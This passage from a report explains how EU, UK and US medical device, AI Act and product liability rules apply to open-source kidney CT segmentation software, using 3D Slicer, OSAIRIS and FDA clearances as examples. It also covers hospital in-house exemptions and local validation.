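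MITK, from the German Cancer Research Center, has the bluntest warning. Its licence allows commercial use, but the software "must not be used in patient care", according to MITK's *Medical Imaging Interaction Toolkit Documentation*. On its home page, however, the project invites users to add plugins for their "clinical or research workflow", and MITK's *Research Platform* mentions developing entire solutions for clinical studies or commercial use. These statements can both be true, since a company may build a device from a toolkit that is not itself a device. But a hospital physicist who reads only the home page might miss the restriction, so the kidney program's developers should put the warning on every page that mentions clinics.

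The promotional text for MONAI Label, a server that suggests masks inside viewers such as 3D Slicer, carries more risk. MONAI describes it as a way to create annotated datasets and build annotation models "for clinical evaluation", which suits a labelling tool. Another MONAI page recommends it for organ segmentation, tumour detection and anatomical measurements, and lists its connections to viewers and hospital image archives under the heading "Clinical Integration". In context, the page is still about annotation, but a regulator could quote "tumour detection", and "labelling tumours" would describe the function just as well.

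None of these licences prohibits clinical use, but some others do. Mass General Brigham's *BrainIAC Research-Only License* (2026) permits only non-commercial academic research and education, and its definition of commercial use includes clinical workflows and decision support. Brigham and Women's Hospital belongs to the same group, so its approach to 3D Slicer was not group-wide policy. A hospital that ignores the ban breaches the licence, and the ban is good evidence that the developers did not intend a medical purpose.

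Such a ban forbids a whole field of use, so the kidney program may not qualify as open source under EU laws that give open-source software special treatment. These laws generally describe it as software that people can freely use, change and share. When the Open Source Initiative, which reviews licences, discussed the 3D Slicer licence in 2021, reviewers doubted that even a requirement to use the software for legal purposes was consistent with the initiative's definition of open source. The developers can instead keep a standard licence and state the program's purpose in the README.

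### How a company turns the code into a device

The best-documented example is Polarean's lung software, XENOVIEW VDP. The patient inhales specially prepared xenon gas during a magnetic resonance scan, and the software segments the lungs and classifies the xenon signal inside them, according to Innolitics. Polarean did not write the program. The software company Kitware (2023) built it on 3D Slicer, using Polarean's technology, and also helped with documentation for the FDA. But Polarean was the applicant, and the FDA cleared the product on 23 December 2022, 84 days after receiving the submission, as *K223071 Xenoview VDP* records. (Kitware and 3D Slicer both call the product FDA-approved, but 510(k) products are "cleared".)

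The hypothetical company from the labelling project could do the same with the kidney program. It would copy the code and weights from one release to its own repository and stop taking changes from the public project automatically. It would then have to decide which parts to treat as its own software and which as third-party software.

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, calls third-party code of this kind "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that nobody developed for use in the device, as well as older software without adequate development records. It isn't an insult, and well-run projects qualify. For each such item, the company has to:

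- record its name, its maker and the exact version
- state what the device needs the item to do, and what hardware and software the item needs in turn, unless a failure could not harm anyone
- review the published list of known bugs for any that could lead to harm
- plan how to deal with updates, security fixes and the end of support.

Suppose someone reports on the public bug list that the program shifts masks by one slice when a scan has uneven spacing. With slices 3 mm apart, the planner could show the edge of a tumour 3 mm from its true position. The company can fix the bug itself, make the planner reject such scans, or show that the planner never uses the faulty function, but it can't just wait for volunteers to fix the bug.

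Under the standard, the company cannot treat the whole medical program as SOUP (software of unknown provenance). A firm that only puts a new logo on the kidney program's installer therefore still needs its own requirements, design, risk analysis and tests for the finished planner.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on off-the-shelf software takes a similar approach. It covers generally available components whose development the device maker does not fully control. The maker should explain what the component does, how it knows the component works, and how it will keep track of it. For riskier devices, the maker should also show that the original developers used suitable methods and explain how it would maintain the component if they stopped doing so. For devices that can connect to the internet, US law also requires a software bill of materials, which lists the software components, including open-source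 ones.

European guidance also makes the final manufacturer responsible for code that others wrote. Under the 2022 Blue Guide, the manufacturer should foresee the risks of software in the finished product, including safety-related cyber risks, according to Cooley's *The new blue* (2022).

Companies can share some of this work. In the forum thread *Clinical use of Slicer extensions*, a developer who was helping with several products based on 3D Slicer described reusing the same platform requirements, test plans and test results for all of them. Each company still has to check that the shared tests cover how its own product uses the platform.

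The weights need the most attention. If nobody recorded which scans the published model was trained on, the company cannot be sure that its test scans were not among them, and may have to retrain the model. It then has to test the finished product on independent data. In July, the FDA (2026) cleared a comparable product, Infervision's InferOperate Suite, whose uses include surgical planning. On 57 scans, the software's mean Dice score was 0.98 for kidneys, against a target of 0.85, and 0.85 for the renal artery, against a target of 0.80. The kidney target was lenient, since a model could meet it and still be much less accurate than careful human annotators. The artery result is more relevant to a surgeon, although small errors lower Dice scores sharply in thin structures.

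In its clearance letter, the FDA also lists Infervision's ongoing duties, which include registering, labelling the device truthfully, reporting harmful incidents and running a quality system. A company that takes responsibility for a device accepts these duties for as long as it sells the device, and nobody in a volunteer project has agreed to them.

### The AI Act's open-source exemption

Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exemption also does not cover prohibited systems or systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots.

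It therefore fails for the clinical version of the kidney program, which would probably be high-risk under the Act as adopted in 2024, because most software for planning treatment needs assessment by a notified body. Offering the program for free does not reliably avoid this. Placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, but the Act's definition of putting into service doesn't include that condition. It covers supplying a system directly to the organisation that will use it, for first use for its intended purpose. A university can therefore put a surgical planner into service by giving it to a hospital for free.

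The exemption does apply to the labelling version, but its publisher would have few duties under the Act anyway. Someone who publishes only the weights may not need the exemption, because the Act's recitals treat a model as one part of an AI system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface.

Article 25 is more useful to the developers. It requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs, but it exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, and a model that only outlines kidneys and their tumours is clearly not one. The planner's maker therefore cannot use Article 25 to demand training records from the kidney program's developers, although it must still meet its own duties. If the records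 do not exist, it should choose another model or train its own.

### Liability when a mask harms a patient

Device law determines who may supply a product, but if a defective product injures someone, product liability law determines who pays. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies through national implementing laws to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software run as an online service. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

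The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its recitals, contributing to such software or providing it on an open repository does not by itself make it available on the market. The recitals also do not count "mere source code" as a product, but this exclusion may offer less protection than it seems to for a Python program that runs as published.

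Suppose the planner company builds the free kidney model into its product, the model leaves one side of a tumour out of its outline, and the surgeon therefore leaves cancer behind. The patient can claim against the company even though the fault was in the free code. The kidney program's developers are not liable under the directive, because they never placed a product on the market. The directive's recitals describe almost exactly this case.

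The result can change if the developers sell a hosted version, or if they supply the program in exchange for personal data that they use for anything other than improving the program's security, compatibility or interoperability. TotalSegmentator sends its developers anonymous usage statistics, which users can switch off, and truly anonymous statistics are not personal data. A download form that requires a name and hospital address for a marketing list is much harder to defend.

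Breaking device law makes a liability claim harder to defend against. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety requirements that protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered, and the defendant then has to rebut the presumption. A company that sells a surgical planner without a CE mark could easily be in that position. A disclaimer in the software licence won't protect the company, because the directive does not let a business exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and the patient never agreed to the licence.

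Developers of free software can still be liable despite the carve-out, because the directive leaves national negligence law in place. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. A developer who knows that the program sometimes swaps left and right, but hides the bug and tells a surgeon that the program is safe, could face a claim almost anywhere.

### What the kidney program's developers should write, avoid and record

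The developers first have to decide what they want. If they want surgeons to use the program, changing the website will not help, and they need an organisation that will act as manufacturer. If they want to supply only annotators and researchers, they can put a short statement in the README, the manual, the model card and the program's start screen:

> We offer this program for labelling datasets and for retrospective research on kidney CT, not for diagnosing, monitoring or treating patients. It has no FDA clearance or CE mark.

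The first sentence matters most because it gives the program a purpose that makes sense without patients. The rest of the website has to be consistent with that purpose.

| Wording on the website | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan a partial nephrectomy in minutes" | States a treatment purpose | "Draws draft kidney and tumour masks for annotators to correct" |
| "Finds tumours that radiologists miss" | Claims a diagnostic benefit | "Marks kidney tumours on CT; the test report lists missed and false ones" |
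| "Clinical-grade accuracy" | Implies that the program is fit for patients | The Dice scores, with the number of scans and where they came from |
| "Contact us to install it in your hospital" | Invites clinical customers | "Contact us about labelling projects and retrospective studies" |

If the developers go on helping surgeons by email, the new wording will do them little good. They should agree on a standard reply to clinical requests and keep copies of the requests and their answers. If someone outside the team writes a tutorial on planning operations, the developers should not link to it from the project's website.

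For each release, the project's maintainers should record the code version, a checksum for the weights, and the sources and licences of the training scans. They should also document the labelling rules, including how they treated the hilum, and publish test results and known bugs. These records help annotators today and would save a future device maker months of work. The maintainers should write down who approves releases and who may speak for the project. Otherwise, a contributor's enthusiastic post about surgery may look like an official statement.

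The program's name also needs protection. 3D Slicer's name and logo are trademarks of Brigham and Women's Hospital, which forbids using them without permission to imply that it endorses a product. The kidney program's university could adopt the same rule. If some of the developers later start a company to sell a surgical planner, the company should use a different name and website, so that no surgeon downloads the research version thinking the company's clearance covers it.

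## Hospitals that use open-source or self-built tools on their own patients

Suppose a children's hospital in the EU downloads the kidney program to plan operations on children who have Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer, in both kidneys. The surgeons try to save as much healthy tissue as they can. The program's developers now offer it only for labelling and retrospective research, so they are not responsible for this use. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets the hospital take on the responsibility, without a CE mark or a notified body, if it meets a list of conditions. Britain gives hospitals similar freedom with fewer written conditions, while the United States has no general exemption for them.

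### When a download becomes an in-house device

According to the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG)'s *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), the exemption is for health institutions, meaning organisations whose primary purpose is to treat patients or promote public health. Hospitals qualify, and laboratories that support them can too. A university may not, so a hospital can't assume that the exemption covers a finished surgical planner from a university that is a separate legal entity.

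A hospital can make an in-house device by building it from components, combining products or modifying an existing one. It can also make one without changing any code, because MDCG says that Article 5(5) applies when a health institution gives a research-only product a medical purpose. The children's hospital therefore becomes responsible for the kidney program when it decides to plan operations with it.

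The guidance distinguishes an institution's decision to use a tool from an individual professional's decision. If one surgeon uses the program on a laptop before an operation, it is less clear that Article 5(5) applies, though national rules on quality of care may. It is risky for a hospital to rely on that distinction, because once its IT department installs the program on the planning workstations, the use looks very much like the institution's own decision.

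The exemption removes most of the MDR's requirements but leaves the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I. For software, these include managing risks, testing the product, protecting it against unauthorised access and following good development practice. The hospital avoids an outside review before first use, but still has to do much of the work that a reviewer would have checked. (Since an in-house device needs no notified body, there is also a good argument that it falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category.)

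### The conditions one by one

The first condition is that the hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity. Hospitals in different towns can be a single legal entity if one organisation runs them, while hospitals or departments that share a building may belong to different ones. Staff may use the software remotely as long as the hospital does not make it available to another entity, but an app that patients use at home does not qualify. The hospital may share the software's results, so the children's hospital can send a mask to another hospital treating the same child.

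The hospital must also make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system. MDCG suggests using the MDR's list for commercial manufacturers as a guide, and accepts a system that covers only the departments involved. It does not require certification to ISO 13485. Building a system from nothing is still a lot of work for a hospital. Ross (2026) describes one that an NHS software team in London has put online as a template for other hospitals. That system had been through 18 internal audits and three external ISO 13485 audits by two notified bodies. A template saves writing, but a hospital that adopts it still has to follow its procedures to have a quality system.

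The third condition is usually the hardest. The hospital must justify in its records why an equivalent device on the market cannot meet the specific needs of its patient group, or cannot meet them at the appropriate level of performance. MDCG excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons, so a hospital cannot choose the free kidney program only because a CE-marked planner costs €40,000 a year.

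Equivalence has technical, biological and clinical aspects. The biological aspects concern contact with the body, so they hardly matter for software. The clinical aspects include the disease, the patients and the kind of user. In one of MDCG's examples, a hospital treats children, but the marketed products are for adults and the measured values differ significantly between the two groups. The children's hospital has a similar case if every CE-marked kidney planner available in its country is for adults. A radiotherapy department that wants outlines of adult kidneys would have a much weaker case, since commercial products already produce them.

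MDCG expects a hospital to search the market before making its own device. The hospital can search EUDAMED, the EU's device database, and ask manufacturers. If a vendor offers a trial, testing the product on 20 of the hospital's old scans would be more convincing than comparing brochures.

The remaining conditions are mostly about records:

- If the national authority asks, the hospital must explain how it uses the device and why it made or modified it.
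- It must publish a declaration with its name and address, details that identify the device, and a statement that the device meets the Annex I requirements. It must list and justify any exceptions.
- It must document the manufacturing facility and process, the design, the performance data and the intended purpose, and then make the device accordingly. For software, the "facility" is mainly the computers and tools with which staff build and test each version.
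- It must review its experience with patients and correct any problems.

If a surgeon fixes a bad mask without reporting it, the fix protects one child, but the engineers learn nothing from it. The hospital should save both the original and corrected masks and have someone review them every month.

The Article 5(5) exemption does not cover devices made on an industrial scale, but the article does not define the term. MDCG considers the volume, the manufacturing process and commercial aspects together. For laboratory tests, it says that analysing many samples does not automatically make production industrial, and the same reasoning should apply to a program that processes thousands of scans in one hospital. EU countries may also restrict certain in-house devices or require hospitals to notify the authority, so the hospital has to check national law before it starts.

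### The proposed changes to Article 5(5)

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025, would relax several of these conditions:

| Matter | Current position | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Never to another legal entity | Also to another health institution, if public health, patient safety or a patient's health justifies it, or for a public health emergency |
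| An equivalent device appears later | Review the justification and start moving to the marketed device if it meets the need | The hospital may keep making and using its own for up to 10 years after learning of the other |
| Documentation | Must cover the facility, process, design, performance and purpose | Must be detailed enough for the authority to check the relevant Annex I requirements |
| Making each device as documented | A separate condition | Deleted |

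After a transfer, both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable, and the receiving hospital would have to report incidents to the one that supplied it. Hospitals would still need a quality system, a public declaration and a review of experience with the device. They would also still have to meet the condition about equivalent devices on the market, which the European Commission wants to drop only for laboratory tests.

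The right to transfer would help small hospitals most. The BioMed Alliance, a group of European medical societies, supports less paperwork and safe sharing between health institutions, but insists that simplification must not weaken safety standards (BioMed Alliance, 2026). The second hospital would still need a health-related reason, and it would probably not be enough that another hospital had already built the tool and was offering it for free.

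None of this is law yet. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has backed a version that largely keeps the original text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a final text. Until that text applies, a hospital should plan around the current conditions.

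### The British position

Great Britain has no list of conditions like the one in Article 5(5). The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover devices placed on the market or put into service. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats a device that a hospital makes for its own patients as outside those rules if it stays within one legal entity. Such a device needs neither a CE mark nor the British equivalent, the UKCA mark. The rules apply if the hospital supplies the device to another legal entity, even for free. Each NHS trust, which runs one or more hospitals, is a separate legal entity, so the NHS as a whole cannot count as one manufacturer.

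Unlike an EU hospital, a British hospital does not have to show that no marketed product meets its needs, but it still has safety duties. In England, the NHS clinical risk standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require those who make and deploy health software to keep a hazard log and write a safety case, supervised by a registered clinician. The Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine also publishes best-practice guidance on in-house devices, including software. A trust that follows the standards and this guidance will have many of the records that Article 5(5) requires. The government has been revising the 2002 regulations, so the trust should check the MHRA's current guidance before it begins.

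Northern Ireland follows the MDR, so Article 5(5) applies there. A UK government memorandum on the Commission's proposal says the amendments would apply there too.

### OSAIRIS at Addenbrooke's

Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge turned an open-source toolkit into a clinical tool called OSAIRIS, which outlines healthy organs for radiotherapy of prostate and head and neck cancers. OSAIRIS grew out of InnerEye, an eight-year collaboration between the hospital and Microsoft Research. Microsoft released the InnerEye tools as open source, according to HTN's *Cambridge University Hospitals deploys AI models into routine clinical practice*. Microsoft intended the toolkit for research and development and did not offer it as a medical device.

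The hospital's trust therefore had to do the work of a manufacturer. UKAuthority reports that the trust built OSAIRIS with the InnerEye toolkit and Microsoft's cloud service, using £500,000 from the NHS AI Lab. Amy Edwards, a clinical engineer on the project, told National Health Executive that the team met to think of everything that could go wrong and every way someone could use the tool incorrectly, then looked for ways to deal with each risk.

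In what the NHS called "Turing tests", doctors could not tell the software's outlines from a colleague's. This is encouraging, but an outline can look like human work and still be wrong, and such an error may be harder to catch than an obviously strange one.

In *OSAIRIS*, published in *Clinical Oncology*, Constantinou, Hoole and colleagues (2024) report the trust's evaluation, which looked at more than the appearance of the outlines. They argue that evaluations of auto-contouring typically concentrate on accuracy and ignore safety and whether staff find the tool useful. They evaluated OSAIRIS as part of developing it into a medical device, and describe it as a time-saving tool for use alongside a clinician. Other hospitals would do well to copy this approach, because the time saved and the errors missed both depend on how staff work with the outlines.

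Reported time savings vary a lot. Cambridge University Hospitals' *AI cuts waiting times for cancer patients in NHS first* says that specialists using OSAIRIS can plan treatments about two and a half times faster than they could alone. HTN reported that InnerEye could cut preparation time by up to 90%. UKAuthority gives three hours as the upper end for outlining by hand. For a case that long, the first figure would leave 72 minutes of work and the second 18. The 90% figure is a best case, and the two figures may cover different tasks. A hospital planning its staffing should start from the lower saving and then time its own cases.

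Addenbrooke's most likely used OSAIRIS under the British treatment of in-house devices, since its trust developed the software and uses it on its own patients. That treatment would not cover giving a finished product to another trust. However, the University of Cambridge says that hospitals in Birmingham also use OSAIRIS and that University College London Hospitals are implementing it, and these belong to separate trusts.

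This may be partly because the project gives users the documentation for a technical file (the record of a device's design, risks and tests) along with the code. A second trust could use both to build and test its own version, and take responsibility for it as an in-house device. If it only installed the finished software and changed the logo, the MHRA could reasonably treat this as one trust supplying a device to another.

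The University of Cambridge says OSAIRIS has been running at Addenbrooke's since October 2020, though that period probably includes use of the earlier InnerEye models. Microsoft has since archived the InnerEye code, so a hospital that depends on it has to fix bugs and security problems without Microsoft's help. An in-house team needs money for maintenance long after its development grant runs out.

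### Why the United States has no equivalent exemption

US device law has no provision for hospitals like Article 5(5). The closest is 21 CFR 807.65(d), which exempts licensed practitioners, such as doctors and dentists, from registering with the FDA if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. It also removes the need for a 510(k), as does the research exemption in the same regulation.

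The FDA applies this to software in its policy on device software functions and mobile medical applications. In its example, a doctor creates an app that records a patient's heart rhythm and gives it to patients. The FDA does not consider the doctor a manufacturer, even if other doctors in the same group practice give the app to their patients. It would consider the doctor a manufacturer if the doctor promoted the app for general use by other physicians.

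A urologist who adapts the kidney program for a four-doctor practice fits the exemption quite well. It is a poor fit for a university hospital with 900 doctors, whose salaried engineers build a planner for every surgical department, because the hospital is a corporation and the engineers have no medical licence. The hospital's lawyers can argue that the engineers work under a surgeon's direction, but the regulation does not mention hospitals. The exemption also does not change the definition of a device, so the FDA could still act against a dangerous one.

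Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers the "practice of medicine", stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes or administers a *legally marketed* device to a patient for any condition. A surgeon may therefore use a cleared liver planner on a kidney if that is sound medical judgement. Doctors often assume that the section protects them more broadly, but it does not make an unauthorised program legal, so it is little help to someone who wants to build one. It also leaves the ban on promoting unapproved uses in place.

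In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories develop and run themselves. The court reasoned that these tests are professional services, while devices are physical products. A hospital could now argue that segmenting its patient's scan with its own software is likewise part of a medical service.

That argument looks weaker for software than for laboratory tests. Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device in 2016, evidently assuming that others were devices. Hospital software also has no federal quality law of its own, as laboratories do. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a clinic's claim that making a stem-cell product from its patients' own cells was simply the practice of medicine.

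Medical physicists, who look after the equipment and dose calculations in radiotherapy, commonly write small programs to check a calculation or move contours between systems. Their usual safeguard is commissioning, the testing a department does before it uses new equipment on patients. If every such program needed a 510(k), most departments would stop writing them, including the ones that catch errors in commercial products. A lawyer could respond that commissioning shows whether a tool works but doesn't establish whether the hospital was legally allowed to use it.

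The physicists have the better case for a script that double-checks a cleared system's output, because the worst likely result is a false alarm or a missed error. Their case is much weaker for a model that draws the tumour outline a surgeon will use to guide the cut. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Gottlieb thinks the law should regulate these systems, but not as commercial devices, and three experts RAPS interviewed agreed.

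Until Congress acts, a large American hospital that wants to plan operations with the kidney program has two fairly safe choices: buy a cleared product instead, or use the program in an approved study. If it prefers to rely on 807.65(d), it should first get written legal advice and keep the program strictly within the practice.

### Models for a 3D printer

Some surgeons prefer to plan with a physical model. In *From medical imaging data to 3D printed anatomical models* (2017), Bücking and colleagues showed how to make one with free and open-source software and an ordinary 3D printer. They segmented CT scans, turned each mask into a mesh (a surface of small triangles), cleaned up the mesh and printed models of ribs, a liver and a lung in plastic.

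Each step can change the anatomy. Software usually smooths the mesh because voxels leave steps on the surface. If smoothing moves the surface of a round 3 cm tumour inwards by 1 mm, the printed tumour is 2.8 cm across and has lost 19% of its volume. A hospital can measure the print with callipers, or scan it with CT and compare the result with the original mask. Scanning is better for a kidney, which has few straight edges to measure.

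In the EU, a printed model for planning a particular child's operation has a medical purpose, so the hospital should cover both the software and the print in its Article 5(5) records. MDCG counts making a device from raw materials as manufacture and says that a hospital should make no more than it expects to need. Custom-made devices follow other rules, but they require a written prescription that sets specific design characteristics. A surgeon who asks only for "a model of this kidney" has not written one. If the hospital prints a model only to explain the operation to the parents, there is a decent case that it is not a device.

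Since 2018, the FDA has cleared commercial software for 3D printing anatomical models used in diagnosis. In a 2021 discussion paper on printing in hospitals, it asked who should be responsible for the results but did not set a policy. An American hospital that prints surgical models with open-source software therefore faces the same uncertainty as one that shows them on a screen.

### Local validation at the children's hospital

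No rule sets how many scans the children's hospital must test. The hospital cannot rely on the developers' results, because they trained the model on scans of adults. Children's kidneys are smaller and have less fat around them, which makes their edges harder to see on CT. Wilms tumours also look different from most adult kidney cancers.

The hospital finds 60 old scans of children with Wilms tumour and keeps them out of any retraining. Paediatric radiologists draw the reference standard without seeing the model's masks, as in the labelling project. Before running the program, the team decides what counts as a serious error, for example a missed tumour more than 1 cm across, or a tumour edge misplaced by more than 3 mm near a planned cut. It then reports each error separately, because the average Dice score could be high even if the model missed a second tumour.

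If none of the 60 masks has a serious error, the true rate could still be almost 5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A hospital with so few patients can't get that figure much lower by itself, so its safety case has to depend partly on the surgeon's review, which the hospital should also test. It can plant mistakes in 15 of 40 masks, shuffle them and ask the surgeons to check all 40 in the time they would normally have. If they miss four of the 15, the hospital needs a slower or better-designed check, such as requiring the surgeon to step through every slice near the cut before the program unlocks the 3D view.

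The hospital could reasonably start clinical use after passing both tests, with surgeons making their usual plan from the CT scan before they open the mask. If it instead uses the program to treat the first patients to find out whether the program is safe, it is running a clinical investigation and needs the approvals for one.

### Who signs

The MDR does not specify who must sign the public declaration. MDCG's suggested form has a line for the name, function and signature of the responsible person or persons. The hospital as an institution is making the device, so the medical director, or someone else with the power to stop its use, should sign the declaration. The lead surgeon should sign the intended purpose and the judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks. A medical physicist or engineer, preferably one who did not adapt the code, should sign the test report.

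The statement of purpose can be short:

> This software drafts outlines of kidneys and tumours on contrast CT scans of children with Wilms tumour, for surgeons in this hospital to check and correct when planning kidney-sparing operations.

It leaves out diagnosis, radiotherapy and adults. If the hospital's radiotherapy department later asks to use the outlines, the team must justify, test and declare that use separately.

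### What ends the exemption

| Event | Effect under the current EU rules |
|---|---|
| Another hospital in the same legal entity starts using the program | The exemption continues, but the team should test it on that hospital's scanners |
| The hospital gives its adapted version to a separate legal entity | The program no longer qualifies as an in-house device |
| A separate hospital takes the public code and makes its own device | Each hospital needs its own justification, tests and declaration |
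| The hospital segments scans for another hospital and returns the masks | Probably continues if only its own staff run the program; it should ask the national authority |
| A CE-marked equivalent appears | The original justification stands, but the hospital must review it and may have to start moving to the new product |

Giving the adapted version away is the most abrupt of these events. According to MDCG, a device cannot be in-house if anyone uses it outside the institution's legal entity at any time in its lifecycle. Emailing the installer to a second hospital could therefore end the first hospital's exemption. But written procedures are not devices, so the first hospital may share its test protocol, labelling rules and instructions for surgeons. The second hospital can then download the public release and use these documents to build and validate its own version.

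Publishing the adapted version online is riskier than sharing a protocol. MDCG's guidance does not cover open-source releases, but a public download lets other legal entities use the device. The hospital can send general bug fixes to the kidney program's developers, who offer the software for research, while keeping its surgical configuration and the instructions for installing it private.

The exemption ends more slowly when an equivalent device comes on the market. Suppose a company launches a CE-marked planner for children two years later. The hospital should run it on the same 60 scans and compare the serious errors. If the new planner misses tumours that the kidney program finds, the hospital can record this and keep using its own program. If the new planner is at least as good and meets the patients' needs, MDCG expects the hospital to start switching to it but sets no deadline. Moving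 new patients to the marketed planner within a year seems reasonable, since surgeons need training and the hospital has to buy the product. Under the Commission's proposal, the hospital could instead keep its own version for up to 10 years, but it would have to pay for maintenance throughout.

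## Getting a segmentation product authorised in the United States

Suppose a company wants to sell a clinical version of the kidney program to American hospitals, for planning operations and for radiotherapy. Both uses make the software a device that the decision-support exclusion does not cover, so the company needs the FDA's permission first. Which regulation fits each use depends on what doctors will do with the output. If the software outlines a kidney, the FDA mainly checks how closely the outline matches an expert's. If it points to a spot that might be cancer, the company may also have to show that doctors diagnose better with its help, which takes a far more expensive study.

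### Regulations, product codes and predicates

The FDA divides devices into types. A regulation describes each type and sets its class, and one or more three-letter product codes identify narrower groups within it. A new type of device starts in class III, which normally means premarket approval, the strictest form of review. A company usually avoids premarket approval by filing a 510(k), which compares its product with an older device, the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company can also cite a *reference device*, which supplies a test method or a benchmark but is not the basis for equivalence.

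Most segmentation software falls under 21 CFR 892.2050, "medical image management and processing system", a class II type. The regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *QKB · Radiological Image Processing Software For Radiation Therapy*, covers software for processing images that a trained practitioner will interpret, with functions such as segmentation, 3D visualisation and semi-automated measurements. Tools that only transfer images and let users zoom and pan have a separate regulation (eCFR, *Medical image communications device*), which would hardly cover a model that outlines a kidney.

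The special controls in 892.2050 consist only of voluntary standards for image formats and a display test pattern. They do not specify how many scans to test or who should outline them. Companies learn what the FDA expects from its guidance, earlier clearances and reviewers' questions.

Segmentation products use three codes under this regulation:

- LLZ is for general image processing, including drawing tools without AI.
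- QIH is for automated image processing with AI. FDA's *Product Classification* notes that training data typically affect how such devices perform.
- QKB is for AI image processing in radiotherapy. It excludes software that calculates the primary radiation dose or optimises the treatment plan, according to FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle*.

QIH and QKB both exclude "adaptive" AI, meaning software that goes on learning after release.

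### Where an outline becomes a detection

Four neighbouring regulations cover software that points out or assesses suspected disease. The Federal Register (2025) lists their product codes:

| What the software gives the doctor | Regulation | Product codes |
|---|---|---|
| An outline of an organ or a known tumour | 892.2050 | LLZ, QIH, QKB |
| An assessment of a lesion that the doctor has picked out | 892.2060 | POK |
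| A mark on a possible lesion | 892.2070 | MYN |
| An alert that a scan may need urgent reading | 892.2080 | QAS, QFM |
| A mark on a possible lesion and an assessment of it | 892.2090 | QBS, QDQ |

The evidence a company needs can differ greatly between 892.2050 and 892.2060. Under 892.2060, it must test the software alone and also show that the software "improves reader performance" (eCFR, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*). Companies usually show this by having several doctors read the same scans with and without the software, a study that 892.2050 does not require. With 12 radiologists and 200 scans, such a study involves 4,800 readings.

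Software that outlines tumours can fall under 892.2050. In March 2025 the FDA cleared a version of Siemens' auto-contouring product, AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, whose intended use excluded detecting or contouring lesions. The next version, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, outlines "known (diagnosed) brain metastases", tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere, and it stayed under 892.2050. The patients have already been diagnosed and referred for radiotherapy, and Siemens states that the software is not for diagnosis.

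The classification depends heavily on the word "known". In Siemens' tests, the model marked an average of 1.93 spots per scan that were not metastases, so it evidently searches the brain for anything that looks like one and does not just trace tumours that a doctor has pointed out. Varian sells a product with the same function, AI Contouring. In the summary that the FDA published in July 2026, Varian tells physicians to review any metastasis that was not in the original diagnosis. The network may well do the same computation as a detection product, but its stated purpose keeps it under 892.2050.

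Surgical products handle tumours more cautiously. Intuitive's IRISeg, which makes 3D models for planning operations, is the closest match to the kidney program. According to Innolitics' *IRISeg*, the product's algorithm outlines the kidney tissue, artery, vein and urine-collecting system on CT, but users must draw any tumour by hand. A rival product, Ceevra Reveal 3+, makes preliminary outlines of "normal anatomy", according to a description that Innolitics quotes.

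For the kidney program, the same tumour mask could come under different regulations. If a surgeon clicks on a tumour that a radiologist has reported and the software outlines it, 892.2050 fits well. If the software searches every abdominal scan and marks lumps that nobody has reported, it is detecting disease, and 892.2070 or 892.2090 fits better. A label such as "suspicious region" also favours 892.2070 or 892.2090, even if the outline is neat.

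### The rule for measurements with a change plan

A newer regulation, 21 CFR 892.2055, covers machine-learning software that produces measurements from images and has a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the manufacturer can make without a new submission. It began with Caption Health's software for estimating ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The software had no suitable predicate, so Caption Health used the De Novo process, in which the FDA classifies a new type of device that later companies can use as a predicate.

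The FDA granted the request in February 2023 but did not add the regulation to the Code of Federal Regulations until 17 June 2026 (*Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, Federal Register, 2026). Companies still need a 510(k) for products of this type.

Unlike 892.2050, this regulation spells out the evidence. The text in the eCFR requires a company to:

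- describe the algorithm and its limitations
- describe the training data, including how annotators labelled them and which important groups of patients and scans they contain
- test the software on independent data, with enough cases from each important group to give a confidence interval for that group
- document the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong
- tell users which patients and scanners the tests covered, how the software performed in each group, and when it may fail
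- give users a version history and explain how they will learn of changes.

Having to report results for each group can make a test set much larger. Suppose the Dice score for tumours has a standard deviation of 0.15 between patients. A test with 100 patients gives the mean score to within about 0.03, but if only 25 of them have tumours under 3 cm, the mean for those patients is known only to within about 0.06. Matching the precision of the overall result would take 100 patients with small tumours.

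Under 892.2055, software segments an image in order to calculate a measurement. A product that reports tumour volume in millilitres could fit, but a surgical planner, whose main output is the outline, fits 892.2050 better. A manufacturer doesn't need to choose 892.2055 to get a change plan, because the FDA also authorises such plans under QKB, a product code within 892.2050. According to 510k Database, it authorised one for MIM Software's Contour ProtégéAI+ in March 2026.

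### A radiotherapy clearance step by step

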